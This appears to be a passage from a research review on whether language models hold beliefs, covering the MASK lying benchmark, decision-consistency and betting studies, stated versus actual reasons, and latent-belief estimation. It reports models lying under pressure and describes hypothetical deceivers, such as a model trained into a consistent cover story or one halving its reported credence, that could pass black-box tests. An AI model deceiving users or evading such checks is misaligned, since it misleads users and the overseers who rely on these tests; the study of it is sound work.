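Coherent answers would not prove that a model has beliefs, either. A program that writes "50%" for every claim and its negation passes the negation test perfectly.

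### Belief as the answer to a neutral question

To study lying, researchers need to decide what a model believes, despite the philosophical difficulties. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's belief operationally as the answer it gives to a factual question when it is under no pressure to lie, provided that its answers to related questions agree. By this definition, the model lies if it contradicts that belief intending someone to accept what it says.

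The benchmark has 1,500 examples, each about a proposition such as "The US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%". In the pressure condition, the model receives a human-written situation that gives it a reason to say something false, such as writing publicity for a client. In the neutral condition, the model receives only an instruction to be a helpful assistant, and the researchers ask about the proposition directly three times. For yes-or-no propositions, they add two indirect questions. Another model identifies the answer each reply commits to, and a program compares the answers. If the neutral answers disagree with each other, the researchers classify the model as having "no belief" on the matter and therefore unable to lie about it. Avoiding the question under pressure does not count as a lie.

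| Model | Honest | Lied | Beliefs that were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 82.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.6% | 28.0% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 44.5% | 78.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 20.8% | 53.5% | 71.6% |
| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 63.0% | 72.5% |

In the remaining cases the model was evasive or had no consistent belief, which is why Llama 3.1 could lie about as rarely as Claude 3.7 Sonnet but be honest less than half as often. The answers under pressure also varied from run to run. When Ren and colleagues gave GPT-4o each pressure prompt ten times, it lied at least once in 63 per cent of the examples. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but were less honest (−0.60). Even a rough definition of belief has a real advantage here, because a test that counted every false statement as dishonest could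 not have separated the two trends.

Scale Labs, which helped to build the benchmark, also explains that people wrote the pressure prompts to catch out particular models, so the rates do not show how often models lie in ordinary use. In most categories, between 15 and 25 per cent of the prompts directly request the false statement, as do about half of those about disinformation. Ren and colleagues also build the intention to deceive into the situations rather than test for it. A model that writes a false press release on request has produced something misleading, but it may be following an instruction to write in character.

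Other errors make the rates too low. In one example from *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), the proposition is that a church's staff know about rodents in the building. A model can answer honestly on that point and lie about something else in the same conversation. When another model judged whole conversations, it often found lies in ones MASK had labelled honest. These errors matter less for comparing models than for deciding whether a particular reply is a lie.

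The most serious weakness is in the neutral condition, because training affects the answer to a neutral question as much as the answer to any other prompt. Suppose a company has trained a model to deny that its product has a certain fault, although the model has read the engineers' reports. The model denies the fault in answer to all five neutral questions, so MASK records the denial as a firmly held belief. If a pressure prompt then leads the model to admit the fault, MASK records the admission as a lie. The consistency checks do not catch this error, because thorough training makes the denial consistent.

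Ren and colleagues checked their method in two ways. First, people labelled 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automatic result 86.4 per cent of the time, which shows that the program usually applies the definition correctly. Second, Ren and colleagues took GPT-4o out of the role it had been playing and asked whether its earlier statement was true. Its answers matched the benchmark's labels in 83.6 per cent of the cases where it had been either honest or dishonest. This is reassuring about the role-playing, but it is not independent evidence of what the model believes. The check compares two answers given without pressure, so the model with the cover story would pass it too.

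The risk is small for the poverty rate in 2020, because training seems unlikely to have taught a model to misstate the figure whenever anyone asked. The definition is much riskier for the product fault, or for questions about the model's own aims and past conduct, where training may have rewarded a particular answer whether or not it was true.

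## Studies that compare reported probabilities with decisions

If training has made a model's false answers about its beliefs consistent with each other, comparing those answers won't expose them, but comparing them with the model's decisions might. However, decisions also depend on the model's preferences, and experimenters can't assume a preference for the payments that bets and scoring rules offer.

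In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) test whether a model's reported probabilities could be the beliefs behind its decisions, without assuming anything about the model's preferences. They check whether there are any preferences that would lead an agent who believed the reports to make the same decisions. If there are none, the reports cannot be the beliefs behind the decisions.

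### An agent with unknown preferences

Some limit on the agent is necessary, since a completely erratic agent could do anything. Yamin and colleagues use a "near-rational" agent, which favours actions with higher expected utility but doesn't always take the best one. Suppose its credence that a patient is ill is p, and an action a is worth u(a, ill) if the patient is ill and u(a, well) if not. The agent takes each action with a probability q(a), and these probabilities maximise

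Σ q(a) · [p · u(a, ill) + (1 − p) · u(a, well)] − C(q)

where the sum runs over the available actions. The part in square brackets is the action's expected utility. C is a bowl-shaped penalty on the choice probabilities, which can give the agent a reason to spread its choices instead of always taking the same action. With one common choice of C, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(expected utility), the same formula that converts a language model's logits into probabilities at a temperature of 1. If treatment is then worth 1 unit more than the only alternative, the agent treats 73 per cent of the time. Another choice of C describes an agent that is reluctant to depart from a habit.

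The agent may be timid, reckless or even fond of wrong diagnoses. The main restriction is that the value of an action depends only on whether the patient is ill. Without this restriction, someone could explain any decision as a preference, such as a liking for treating men over 50 with an abnormal heart tracing. No observation could distinguish that preference from a belief that such men are more often ill, so Yamin and colleagues count whatever in the decisions predicts illness as belief.

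This convention is reasonable, but it can misdescribe a good doctor. She may think two patients are equally likely to be ill and treat only the younger one, because the treatment is dangerous for older patients. If age also predicts illness among patients to whom she assigns the same probability, the test will find hidden information in her decisions even though she reported her probabilities honestly.

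### Two patients with the same report

Suppose a model reports a probability of 0.5 that each of two patients is ill, then treats only one of them. That patient turns out to be ill and the other well. If the model's credence was 0.5 for both, treatment had the same expected utility for both, so the model was equally likely to treat either. An anxious agent would tend to treat both and a relaxed one neither. An undecided agent might treat only one, but it could not tell which patient was ill.

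With two patients this could be luck, since a model that tossed a coin for each would get the same result a quarter of the time. Suppose instead that the model reports 0.5 for 100 patients, of whom 50 are ill, and treats 50 patients, of whom 45 are ill. Someone who knew only the reports would do best to predict 0.5 for everyone, with an average squared error of 0.25. Someone who also knew the decisions would predict 0.9 for the treated patients and 0.1 for the others, which reduces the error to

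0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09

or by 64 per cent. The decisions contain a lot of information about who is ill that the reports leave out.

The sufficiency test requires that, once we know the reported probability, the decision carries no further information about the true outcome. The reports don't have to be accurate. A model that reported 0.9 for all 100 patients would pass if it then treated half of them at random.

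### Choices that follow the report

A model that reports random numbers and decides by tossing coins also passes the sufficiency test, because its decisions contain no information. The monotonicity test therefore checks whether the model's choices are related to its reports. As the reported probability rises, the model should shift towards actions that are worth more if the condition is present.

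With three actions, each one need not become steadily more or less common as p rises. A doctor who can diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer may defer most often when p is in the middle of the range. Let d(a) = u(a, ill) − u(a, well), which is how much more an action is worth if the patient is ill than if the patient is well. Yamin and colleagues prove that the correct requirement is that the average of d(a), weighted by how often the agent takes each action, never falls as p rises. In the made-up example below, d is 1 for diagnosing the disease, 0.5 for deferring and 0 for ruling the disease out.

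| Reported probability | Diagnoses disease | Defers | Rules it out | Average of d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10% | 30% | 60% | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 30% | 50% | 20% | 0.55 |
| 0.8 | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0.80 |

Experimenters don't know d, so a program searches for the values of d, between 0 and 1, that make the smallest rise from one row to the next, called the monotonicity margin, as large as possible. If the margin is positive, some set of preferences fits the choices, and if it is negative, none does. The test is lenient because it would also pass a model that steadily diagnosed the disease less often as its reported probability of disease rose, since those choices could reflect a preference for wrong diagnoses.

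### Four diagnosis tasks

Yamin and colleagues applied the tests to four kinds of diagnosis. They took cases of structural heart disease from hospital records and cases of diabetes from an American health survey. For fever and colic in children, they used probability models built by a paediatrics expert. They drew 200 cases for each task and ran each case five times on four set-ups: GPT-5 with high reasoning, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout.

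In one conversation, the model read a short description of the patient and wrote the probability of the condition. In another, it read the same description and said whether it could make a decision and what it would decide if it had to. Yamin and colleagues combined these two answers into one of three actions: diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. Separate conversations stop the written number from influencing the decision.

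All 16 combinations of set-up and task failed the sufficiency test. To measure by how much, Yamin and colleagues trained a program to predict the true outcome from the reported probability, then trained it again with the decision added. The table shows how much adding the decision reduced squared error, averaged over the four tasks, along with the average monotonicity margin.

| Set-up | Error reduction from adding the decision | Monotonicity margin | Variation between repeated reports | Change in report when the prompt names a scoring rule |
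|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.22 |

These reductions are much smaller than the 64 per cent in the invented example. On heart disease, adding the decision reduced the error by 10 to 22 per cent for every set-up, but across all the tasks the reduction was clearly above zero in only 8 of the 16 pairings. The finding that all 16 fail comes from a more sensitive statistic, which measures how much information the decision and the outcome share once the report is known. Many of these failures are too small to help anyone predict who is ill.

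Repeated reports vary, so noise could also explain why decisions add information, without any concealment. Suppose a model has credences of 0.4 and 0.6 that two patients are ill, but its reports vary by about 0.1 from run to run, so it sometimes reports 0.5 for both. Its decisions come from separate runs and will favour treating the second patient, whom it considers more likely to be ill. The decisions then add information even though the reports are honest apart from the noise. Rounding would have the same effect. Yamin and colleagues kept the five repetitions as separate data points, so some of the measured failure probably comes from noise. Repeating the test with the average of the five reports would show how much.

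They repeated the sufficiency test after correcting the reported probabilities for calibration, and every pairing still failed. This is not surprising, because two patients with the same reported probability also have the same corrected probability.

The monotonicity results were better. The margin was clearly positive in 9 of the 16 pairings and could not be distinguished from zero in 6. Llama 4 Scout slightly violated the condition on the fever task, with a margin of −0.01. No set-up had a clearly positive margin on diabetes. This may mean only that each model made similar choices for most patients, because a model that nearly always defers will have a margin close to zero whatever it believes.

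For the last column of the table, the prompt told the model that it would be scored by squared error. This tests whether the framing of the task changes the reports. In three of the four set-ups, naming the scoring rule changed the reports about as much as asking again did. Llama 4 Scout's reports moved by 0.22, more than twice their usual variation, so it is harder to say which of its reports the decisions should match.

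A further test, which involved no decisions, checked whether the reported probabilities obeyed the law of total probability. The models' errors were usually much larger than those of a statistical program trained on the true probabilities, and no set-up was consistently best. Models that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well on this one. The two kinds of failure are distinct, because an agent can sincerely hold incoherent credences and act on them.

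Wilder, who co-wrote the study, concludes in *Do LLMs have beliefs?* that strong models come close enough to passing that, for simple tasks like these, it is useful to describe them as having beliefs. The restriction to simple tasks matters because the second decision question asked the models to answer yes if the patient was "likely" to have the condition, which is close to asking for the probability in other words. A model that ordered drugs or booked an operation would be acting on its beliefs in a fuller sense, and its actions might fit the probabilities it reports less well.

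### The limits of black-box tests

Yamin and colleagues also prove that no analysis of this kind of data can test for more than these two conditions. Suppose an experimenter has a model's reports, its decisions and the true outcomes, but cannot see inside the model and assumes nothing about its preferences. If the data satisfy both conditions, some near-rational agent that sincerely holds the reported probabilities would produce exactly the same data. If the data violate either condition, no such agent exists.

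They caution that passing is closer to a failure to refute the reports than to a proof that the model believes them, and that a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could pass. A simple deceiver could pass too. Suppose a model always reports half its credence, writing "40 per cent" when it is 80 per cent sure, and treats a patient when its credence is above 50 per cent. Doubling the report gives the credence, so the decision adds no information. Higher reports still go with more treatment, so the model passes both tests.

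An observer sees this model treat whenever it reports more than 25 per cent. An honest agent would do the same if it thought that missing the disease was three times as bad as treating a healthy patient. The observer can't tell the model from the honest agent without knowing how the model weighs the errors, the same difficulty as with the trader's dollars and yen. The comparison will not detect any distortion that keeps the reports in the same order as the credences and never gives two credences the same number. One example is a bonus for sounding confident that adds 0.1 to every report below the maximum.

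So the tests can detect reports that leave out information used in the decisions, but not reports that are consistently too high or too low. They also work only when someone can check the outcome, which excludes questions such as whether a complicated plan has let a thief take a diamond. Smolin and Wilder infer a degree of belief from many answers instead of relying on the written number.

### Estimating the preferences

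Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, used the same tasks and set-ups. They provisionally accepted the reported probabilities as beliefs and estimated the penalties for a false alarm, a missed disease and a deferral that best explained each model's decisions. For instance, if a model strongly tends to diagnose the disease when it reports a probability of 30 per cent, this implies that it treats a missed disease as much worse than a false alarm.

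Yamin and colleagues then calculated how often a model's decision was the best one given its reported probability and a set of costs. The first column of figures below uses costs the model stated when asked. The second uses costs estimated from its decisions. For the third, they added to the decision prompt the probability the model had reported in another conversation, then estimated the costs again.

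| Set-up | Costs the model stated | Costs estimated from decisions | Own probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |

The models described their priorities badly, often exaggerating how much more weight they gave to a missed disease than to a false alarm. Part of the gap between the first two columns is inevitable, because the estimated priorities come from the same decisions they are then used to explain. But a model has still described its priorities badly if they fit only a quarter of its decisions.

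The last column has the most bearing on belief. When GPT-5 with high reasoning was given its reported probability, it always made the decision that followed from it, but when it had only the patient's description, it made a different decision in a quarter of cases. One explanation is that the model can work out a probability and act on one, but doesn't use one when it has only the description. Similarly, a person may choose a restaurant without estimating the chance of a good meal, though she could give an estimate if asked.

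The added probability also changed the costs that best fitted the decisions. The models deferred less, as if deferring had a higher cost. Yamin and colleagues tested this by supplying the true probability instead. If beliefs and preferences were separate parts of the decision, the old costs should have predicted how much the better probabilities improved the decisions. Predicted and actual improvements had a weak negative correlation of −0.26, but allowing the costs to change as well raised it to 0.75. Ramsey's method depends on holding desires fixed while beliefs vary, but a sentence intended to change only the models' beliefs seems to have changed their desires too.

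The estimated costs were not very sensitive to random errors in the reported probabilities. Adding random noise of about 10 per cent to the probabilities changed the typical estimate by at most 2.5 per cent, and using the average of five reports changed it by less than 2 per cent. These checks do not cover systematic errors, and a model that always reported half its credence would still make the estimated costs badly wrong.

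### Bets against stated confidence

De Finetti's method is to offer bets. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, tried this with seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that had opened after the models' training data ended. They obtained a model's confidence in each event, either as a written number or from its output probabilities. Then they showed it the market's probability and asked it to bet up to $100 in line with its beliefs.

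They also specified how the model should value money. If its probability for an event is 0.8 and the market's is 0.6, a ticket on the event is cheap, and a bettor who values every dollar equally should stake the whole $100. If the value of money instead grows with its logarithm, so that losses hurt more than equal gains help, the best stake is

(0.8 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.5

of the capital, or $50. Because the size of a bet requires some arithmetic, Pal and colleagues also recorded simply whether the model bet on the correct side.

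The researchers checked that the models understood the task by offering bets on a fair coin at a market probability of 0.25 or 0.75. Six of the seven models always bet on the correct side, and GPT-4o and both Gemini models staked exactly the right amount. When the bets were on real events, no model chose the side implied by its stated confidence more than 79 per cent of the time, and the GPT models chose the wrong side in most cases. The bets were not random, since the sides a model chose under the two ways of valuing money were correlated at about 0.9.

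The market's probability is evidence, so a forecaster may reasonably revise her estimate after seeing it. If she reports 80 per cent and then learns that the market's probability is 60 per cent, she might lower her estimate to 65 per cent. She should still bet on the event, but less. Deferring to the market can therefore explain small bets, but not bets against the event unless she lowers her estimate below the market's probability.

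Another explanation, which is harder to dismiss, is that some of the models' apparent contradictions could come from poor betting and reveal little about their beliefs. Suppose a model gives an event a 70 per cent chance and the market price implies 85. The correct bet is against the event, because the ticket is overpriced, but a careless bettor may back it because it will probably happen. The coin test would not catch this mistake, since heads and tails are equally likely. Separating out the cases where the likelier side was also underpriced by the model's estimate would settle the matter.

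The other two experiments by Pal and colleagues need no such skill. In one, the models answered trivia questions and could use a search tool if they were unsure. Pal and colleagues measured whether each model searched more often when its confidence was lower, on a scale from −1 to +1, without deciding how unsure it ought to be before searching. Most scores were positive but well below 1, and a few were close to zero. In the other experiment, a user told the model that its answer was wrong, and a consistent model should have changed its answer more often when it was less sure. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did best, while the Gemini models did no better than much smaller open models.

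Calibration was a poor predictor of consistency. Their average correlation across the experiments was only 0.17, though this figure is rough because it is based on seven models. Pal and colleagues offer two explanations. Their methods of measuring confidence may miss the confidence that guides the models' actions, or the models may have no fixed confidence to measure. They think both probably contribute.

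Pal and colleagues found something similar to the GPT-5 diagnosis result in one variation of their experiment. When they told three open models to end each answer with a stated confidence, the models' later responses to the challenge fitted their confidence better. The score rose by 0.19 when the researchers measured confidence by repeated sampling, but by only 0.01 when they used output probabilities. Here too, a written number may help create the connection between confidence and action that experimenters are looking for.

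Studies that penalise wrong answers give similar results. According to *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models mostly keep answering when the penalty for a mistake is very high, even though they would score better by abstaining when their reported confidence is low. This is compatible with Kumaran's finding that reported confidence predicts which answers a model will stand by, because a model can be more willing to stand by its confident answers than its doubtful ones and still not become more cautious as the penalty rises. But if it doesn't become more cautious, its credence can't be inferred from the penalty at which it stops answering.

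### Stated reasons and actual ones

Models also give reasons for their decisions, and Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, tested whether those reasons fit the choices. A model chose between two drugs, each rated low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and named the attribute that mattered most. Other versions used public policies or software instead of drugs. Each option was better than the other on at least one attribute. The study covered four families of models, each with and without extended reasoning.

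From the choices on 400 problems, they estimated a weight for each attribute with the formula

log-odds of choosing A = constant + Σ weight × (A's level − B's level)

where low, medium and high count as −1, 0 and 1. Suppose efficacy has a weight of 1.5 and safety a weight of 1. If drug A is one level better on efficacy and two levels better on safety, efficacy contributes 1.5 and safety 2, so safety is the main driver of the choice.

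On 100 new problems, the formula predicted 80.4 per cent of the models' choices. The attribute a model named was the main driver of its choice in 61.0 per cent of cases. Freedman and Toni conclude that the models have "superficial beliefs", meaning stable patterns of choice that the models can only partly describe.

The 61 per cent agreement partly reflects errors in the formula's predictions. Freedman and Toni identified the driver of the choice that the formula predicted, so when the prediction was wrong, a model that gave a reason for its actual choice could hardly name the right attribute. These cases account for about half of the mismatches, and agreement among the correct predictions must have been nearer 76 per cent. But many problems give a model few reasons to choose from. If the levels are drawn evenly, naming one of the chosen option's advantages at random would identify the driver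 about 60 per cent of the time. The models' reasons are therefore better than random ones, but by less than the percentages alone suggest.

Some mismatches also reflect choices in which two attributes mattered almost equally. Freedman and Toni compared the model's stated reason with the attribute that contributed most to its choice. These differed in 42 per cent of the cases where the two largest contributions were closest, and in 11 per cent where they were furthest apart. The models did not pick reasons carelessly. When Freedman and Toni replaced durability with the symmetry of the packaging or the thickness of the label's border, the models named the replacement as their reason in at most 0.3 per cent of cases.

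Their best evidence comes from 314 cases in which the stated reason and the estimated driver differed. They removed one or the other from the description. Removing the estimated driver changed the model's choice 59 per cent of the time, against 36 per cent for the stated reason. When they instead set the attribute to "medium" for both options, the choice changed 60 per cent of the time for the estimated driver and 31 per cent for the stated reason. So in these cases the formula was usually a better guide to what mattered than the model's stated reason, although the stated reason often mattered too.

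These weights are not credences, and it is unclear whether they express beliefs at all. When a model gives safety a large weight, its choices fit two explanations. It may think that safety does most to improve patients' health over five years, which was the goal it was given, or it may have a habit of favouring safe options.

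## Studies that infer one degree of belief from many answers

A model's written probabilities vary from run to run, and so do its decisions. Yamin and colleagues found that the two did not quite match, but they could not fully separate this noise from a real gap between what a model reports and what it acts on. Smolin and Wilder get round this problem by asking a model many different questions about the same patient and treating each answer as noisy evidence of one hidden degree of belief. They then test how well their estimate of it predicts answers they held back. Examiners similarly estimate a pupil's ability in algebra from twenty answers, any of which could be a slip or a lucky guess.

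### A hidden number

The hidden number, z, lies between 0 and 1. Smolin and Wilder interpret it as the model's degree of belief that, for example, the patient has kidney disease. For a yes-or-no question, they assume that

logit Pr(yes) = α + β · logit(z)

where logit(x) = ln[x / (1 − x)] and β is positive. Each question has its own α and β. A larger α makes the model readier to answer yes whatever it believes, and a larger β makes the answer depend more sharply on z. Suppose that α is 2.2 and β is 2 for the question of whether to screen the patient. The model then recommends screening 10 per cent of the time when z is 0.1, 50 per cent when z is 0.25 and 90 per cent when z is 0.5. Its threshold for screening is 0.25, where the two answers are equally likely.

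When a question asks for a probability, they assume that the model's numerical answers vary, with an average of exactly z. This sets the scale of z, so a z of 0.3 corresponds to an average answer of 30 per cent.

Nobody can observe z, so a program averages over its possible values. It uses about two-thirds of the cases to find the α and β for each question that make the model's answers most probable. For new cases, it infers the likely values of z from some of the answers and predicts the others. The formula treats the answers as independent once z is known, so z has to account for any correlation between them.

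The formula has to stay simple, because a single number can encode any set of answers. Suppose a model answers 15 yes-or-no questions about a patient. Writing 1 for each yes and 0 for each no after a decimal point gives one number, such as 0.101100111010010, that records every answer. *Real numbers, data science and chaos* (2019) extends this idea with a smooth formula that can reproduce any data set, including sounds and pictures, with the right choice of one parameter. Such a number would fit a series of coin tosses equally well, so its fit to a model's answers would not be evidence of belief.

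If a model answered by tossing coins, the formula would fail to predict the held-back answers, but a flexible formula could still predict answers from patterns that have nothing to do with belief. Suppose a model always screens smokers and always refuses to bet that they are ill. A flexible formula could reserve a range of z for smokers and predict both answers correctly, although neither a higher nor a lower risk would make sense of both. Because β is positive for every question, any rise in z that makes screening more likely must also make the bet more likely.

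Smolin and Wilder tested whether their formula was too simple. In one version, they let the relation between z and the answers be curved. In another, they gave each case two hidden numbers instead of one. The second number could have represented, for instance, a reluctance to act in that case. Neither change noticeably improved the predictions.

### Sixteen questions about each case

The experiment covered three subjects, with 500 cases in each. The first was kidney disease, with cases from an American health survey that gave details such as age, weight and blood pressure problems. The second was Werewolf, a game in which players have hidden roles and most of them try to work out through discussion who the werewolves are. The model read a game's transcript as one innocent player would have seen it and judged whether another player was a werewolf. The third was forecasting the results of social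 science experiments. In one experiment, participants read a news item about either rising share prices or a mobile phone network, then rated how well manual workers had done over the past year. The model judged whether the average rating was higher among those who read about share prices.

Each case came with 16 prompts, all of which told the model to reason before answering.

| Kind of prompt | Number | Version for kidney disease |
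|---|---|---|
| Probability as a number | 1 | A number between 0 and 1 |
| Probability in words | 1 | Five options from "very unlikely" to "very likely" |
| Probability range | 1 | A choice of five ranges |
| Plain decision | 1 | Whether to screen the patient |
| Stated threshold | 4 | Screen if the probability is at least 33.3%, 20%, 10% or 5% |
| Stated costs | 4 | A missed case costs 2, 4, 9 or 19 times as much as a needless screening |
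| Bet | 4 | Win 2, 4, 9 or 19 points if the patient has the disease, otherwise lose 1 |

The thresholds, penalties and bets match, so an agent that simply maximised its expected score would give the same answer to each matching set of questions. For example, someone with credence p who takes a bet at 2 to 1 expects to gain 2p − (1 − p) points, which is positive only if p is above 1/3, or 33.3 per cent. Screening is also worthwhile only above that threshold if a missed case is penalised twice as heavily as a needless screening.

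### How well one number predicts

Smolin and Wilder tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. They inferred z from the three probability questions and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They scored the predictions by concordance, which is how often the prediction gave a patient whom the model screened a higher chance of screening than a patient whom it did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

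The most capable models scored between about 0.8 and 0.95 in all three subjects, and z explained 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the held-back answers. Weaker models scored much lower. The strongest models came close to always answering no below a certain value of z and yes above it, whereas the weakest became only slightly more likely to say yes as z rose.

These predictions relied on having seen the same question asked about other patients. For a harder test, Smolin and Wilder used a single formula for all the threshold, cost and bet prompts:

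logit Pr(yes) = α + β[logit(z) − logit(τ)]

where τ is the threshold that the prompt implies, such as 1/3. They fitted it to two of the three framings and predicted the third, fitted it to two subjects and predicted the third, and then combined the two tests. For the best models, the predictions mostly remained accurate, explaining roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the variation. Someone who had seen such a model handle thresholds and costs in kidney disease and survey experiments could have predicted its bets about werewolves. For weaker models, accuracy dropped considerably.

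For the best models, asking once for a probability worked almost as well as asking all the other questions. Suppose that z inferred from all the other answers has a concordance of 0.90, z inferred from the written probability alone has 0.87, and guessing has 0.50. The written probability then recovers 0.37 of the 0.40 gained over guessing, or about 92 per cent. The actual figure was over 90 per cent for the best models and much lower for weak ones. This fits Yamin and colleagues' finding that most mismatches between reports and decisions were small.

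The strongest models' fitted thresholds were close to the ones in the prompts, however the prompt framed the decision. Weaker models often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to take the equivalent decision about costs. Smolin and Wilder note that risk aversion could make this reasonable. They think a weaker model may have degrees of belief that influence all its answers but not hold them as probabilities it can use in a decision rule. If so, some of the contradictions that Pal and colleagues found between confidence and bets may come from the bets.

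### What good prediction supports

Smolin and Wilder conclude that belief is a useful description of highly capable models in settings like these. They don't claim to have shown that the models really have beliefs, and they accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that the models do.

Even the claim of usefulness depends partly on the prompts. A capable model that has to screen at a threshold of 20 per cent can estimate a probability in its reasoning and compare it with 20. Its decision then follows from the probability it wrote down, so we should expect each to predict the other. Yamin and colleagues found that when they put GPT-5's reported probability in the prompt, its decisions always followed that probability. The model chooses its own threshold only when it is asked for a plain decision, and Smolin and Wilder themselves want to move beyond single decisions.

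A spreadsheet could also pass the basic test. It would need a formula for the risk of kidney disease and a rule for turning the risk into each of the 16 answers, and z would be the result of the formula. The spreadsheet would then have what the philosopher David Chalmers (2025), writing about chatbots in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, calls a "quasi-belief". A system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of something with the belief. This is the interpretationist definition, but Chalmers uses it to define a new term and leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are beliefs. In a passage quoted in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025), he calls quasi-beliefs "cheap", since even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map quasi-believes that the flat has a certain shape.

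Congdon objects that a notion this broad does not capture what separates a language model from a very simple chatbot. This is a fair complaint about the bare definition, but Smolin and Wilder's measurements partly answer it, because they come in degrees and distinguish weak models from strong ones. The spreadsheet would also be useless for Werewolf, whereas one formula predicted a strong model's decisions in all three subjects.

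### Acting on a falsehood

A system that consistently acted as if it believed something false would pass, because the fitting never uses the truth about the patient. A cover story like the one about the product fault would pass this test as well as MASK's consistency checks. Suppose a model once gave some patients a 40 per cent chance of kidney disease, and a drug company then trains it to write "2 per cent" for those patients, decline every bet and advise against screening at every threshold. A z of 0.02 fits all these answers, even if the network still contains the information that the patients are at risk.

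The method is better at detecting a model that always reports half its credence, which would pass both of Yamin and colleagues' tests. When its credence is 20 per cent, the model writes "10 per cent", so z is 0.1, and the prompt's threshold of 20 per cent would appear in the fit as 10 per cent. This mismatch is detectable because here the prompt supplies the weights for the two errors. A mismatch could also mean that the model had misapplied the instruction, but the close match in the strongest models is evidence that they were not reporting half their credence in these tasks.

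Role-play provides real examples of models that act on false beliefs. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play ten historical figures and five typical characters from past eras. One of the figures was Darwin, who believed that a luminiferous aether carries light waves. The researchers began a conversation in which the model had already asserted such a claim, then replied that many experts disagreed. They also asked questions whose answers depended on the claim.

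After training on just 300 answers in character, Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as the character 98 per cent of the time. But it stood by the character's false beliefs in only 14 per cent of challenges and reasoned from them in 35 per cent of follow-up questions. When challenged on true statements that the character would have accepted, it stood by them 65 per cent of the time, so it wasn't giving way to every challenge. The model stated the false beliefs, but they had little influence on its other answers. Asking varied questions can therefore reveal a shallow role that no single question would reveal.

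Sturgeon and colleagues also used Open Character Training, in which a model learns from a written account of a character's outlook and from its own reflections in character. Llama then stood by the false beliefs 62 per cent of the time and reasoned from them 70 per cent of the time. Yet on a probe for truth, the scores of these statements moved only about an eighth of the way from the typical score of a false statement to that of a true one. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that behaviour alone would lead researchers to overstate what models believe. That conclusion depends on the probe, which they concede may track something like plausibility rather than truth.

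None of Smolin and Wilder's 16 prompts challenges the model's answer. If every prompt told the model to answer as a Victorian doctor, a capable model could probably give 16 answers that fitted one z, and z would describe what the doctor would think. *Fictionalism about Personas* uses cases like this to separate prediction from belief. On the fictionalist view, a persona is a fictional character that the model generates, and this includes the helpful assistant it presents by default. We can attribute beliefs to a persona to predict the text without describing the model's own mental states, just as we can often guess a fictional detective's next move from what he suspects, though no real person has that suspicion.

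Anthropic, which makes Claude, likewise compares a pretrained model to an author who must work out what the characters in a story believe and want. An author usually knows more than the characters do. If the comparison also holds for the trained assistant, z could accurately measure the assistant's credence while the network held other information, as in the drug company's model.

### The model, the conversation or the character

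In the main experiment, each of the 16 answers came from a separate prompt and had its own reasoning. So z captures what a model's answers to one case have in common, which makes the model itself the obvious holder of the belief.

Philosophers have mostly resisted this answer. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) gives Chalmers's reasons. A model is an abstract object, made up of a particular structure and set of parameters, that does not change during a conversation. It also behaves too differently in different contexts to have one coherent set of beliefs. The hardware is also a poor candidate, because one conversation may pass through computers in New York, Texas and California, each of which also serves many other users.

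That leaves the model as it runs in a single conversation, which Beckmann and Butlin call a virtual instance. Chalmers prefers a "thread", which continues even if the company switches to a different model halfway through. Beckmann and Butlin disagree because a model stores internal results for each token as it writes and draws on them later. For example, researchers found that when Claude had to write a line rhyming with "grab it", it represented the word "rabbit" before starting the line. A new model that took over midway would receive only the words so far and would have to compute its own internal states, so it might end the line with "habit". Similarly, if the first model had formed a suspicion about a patient but had not written it down, the suspicion might be lost in the switch.

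Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, describe a more sceptical group, the "illusionists", who regard the characters in chatbot conversations as projections in the user's mind. One of them, Jonathan Birch, argues that too little connects one step of a conversation to the next for any lasting believer to exist. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the stored results provide a far richer connection than the transcript does. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction made at the 101st token draws on 64,000 links to earlier tokens. This is a good answer to the claim that the steps are barely connected, but the number of links doesn't show that any of them carries a belief.

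Beckmann and Butlin add two candidates based on personas. A mind could be the stretch of a conversation in which one persona is active, or the machinery in a model that produces that persona wherever it appears. Oddly, under the second option, if one user convinces a persona that an event happened and another convinces it of the opposite, the same mind believes both. Beckmann and Butlin compare this to a person whose beliefs change over time because of new experiences. The comparison is imperfect, because a person can usually remember the earlier belief and correct it, while information from one conversation is ordinarily unavailable in the other.

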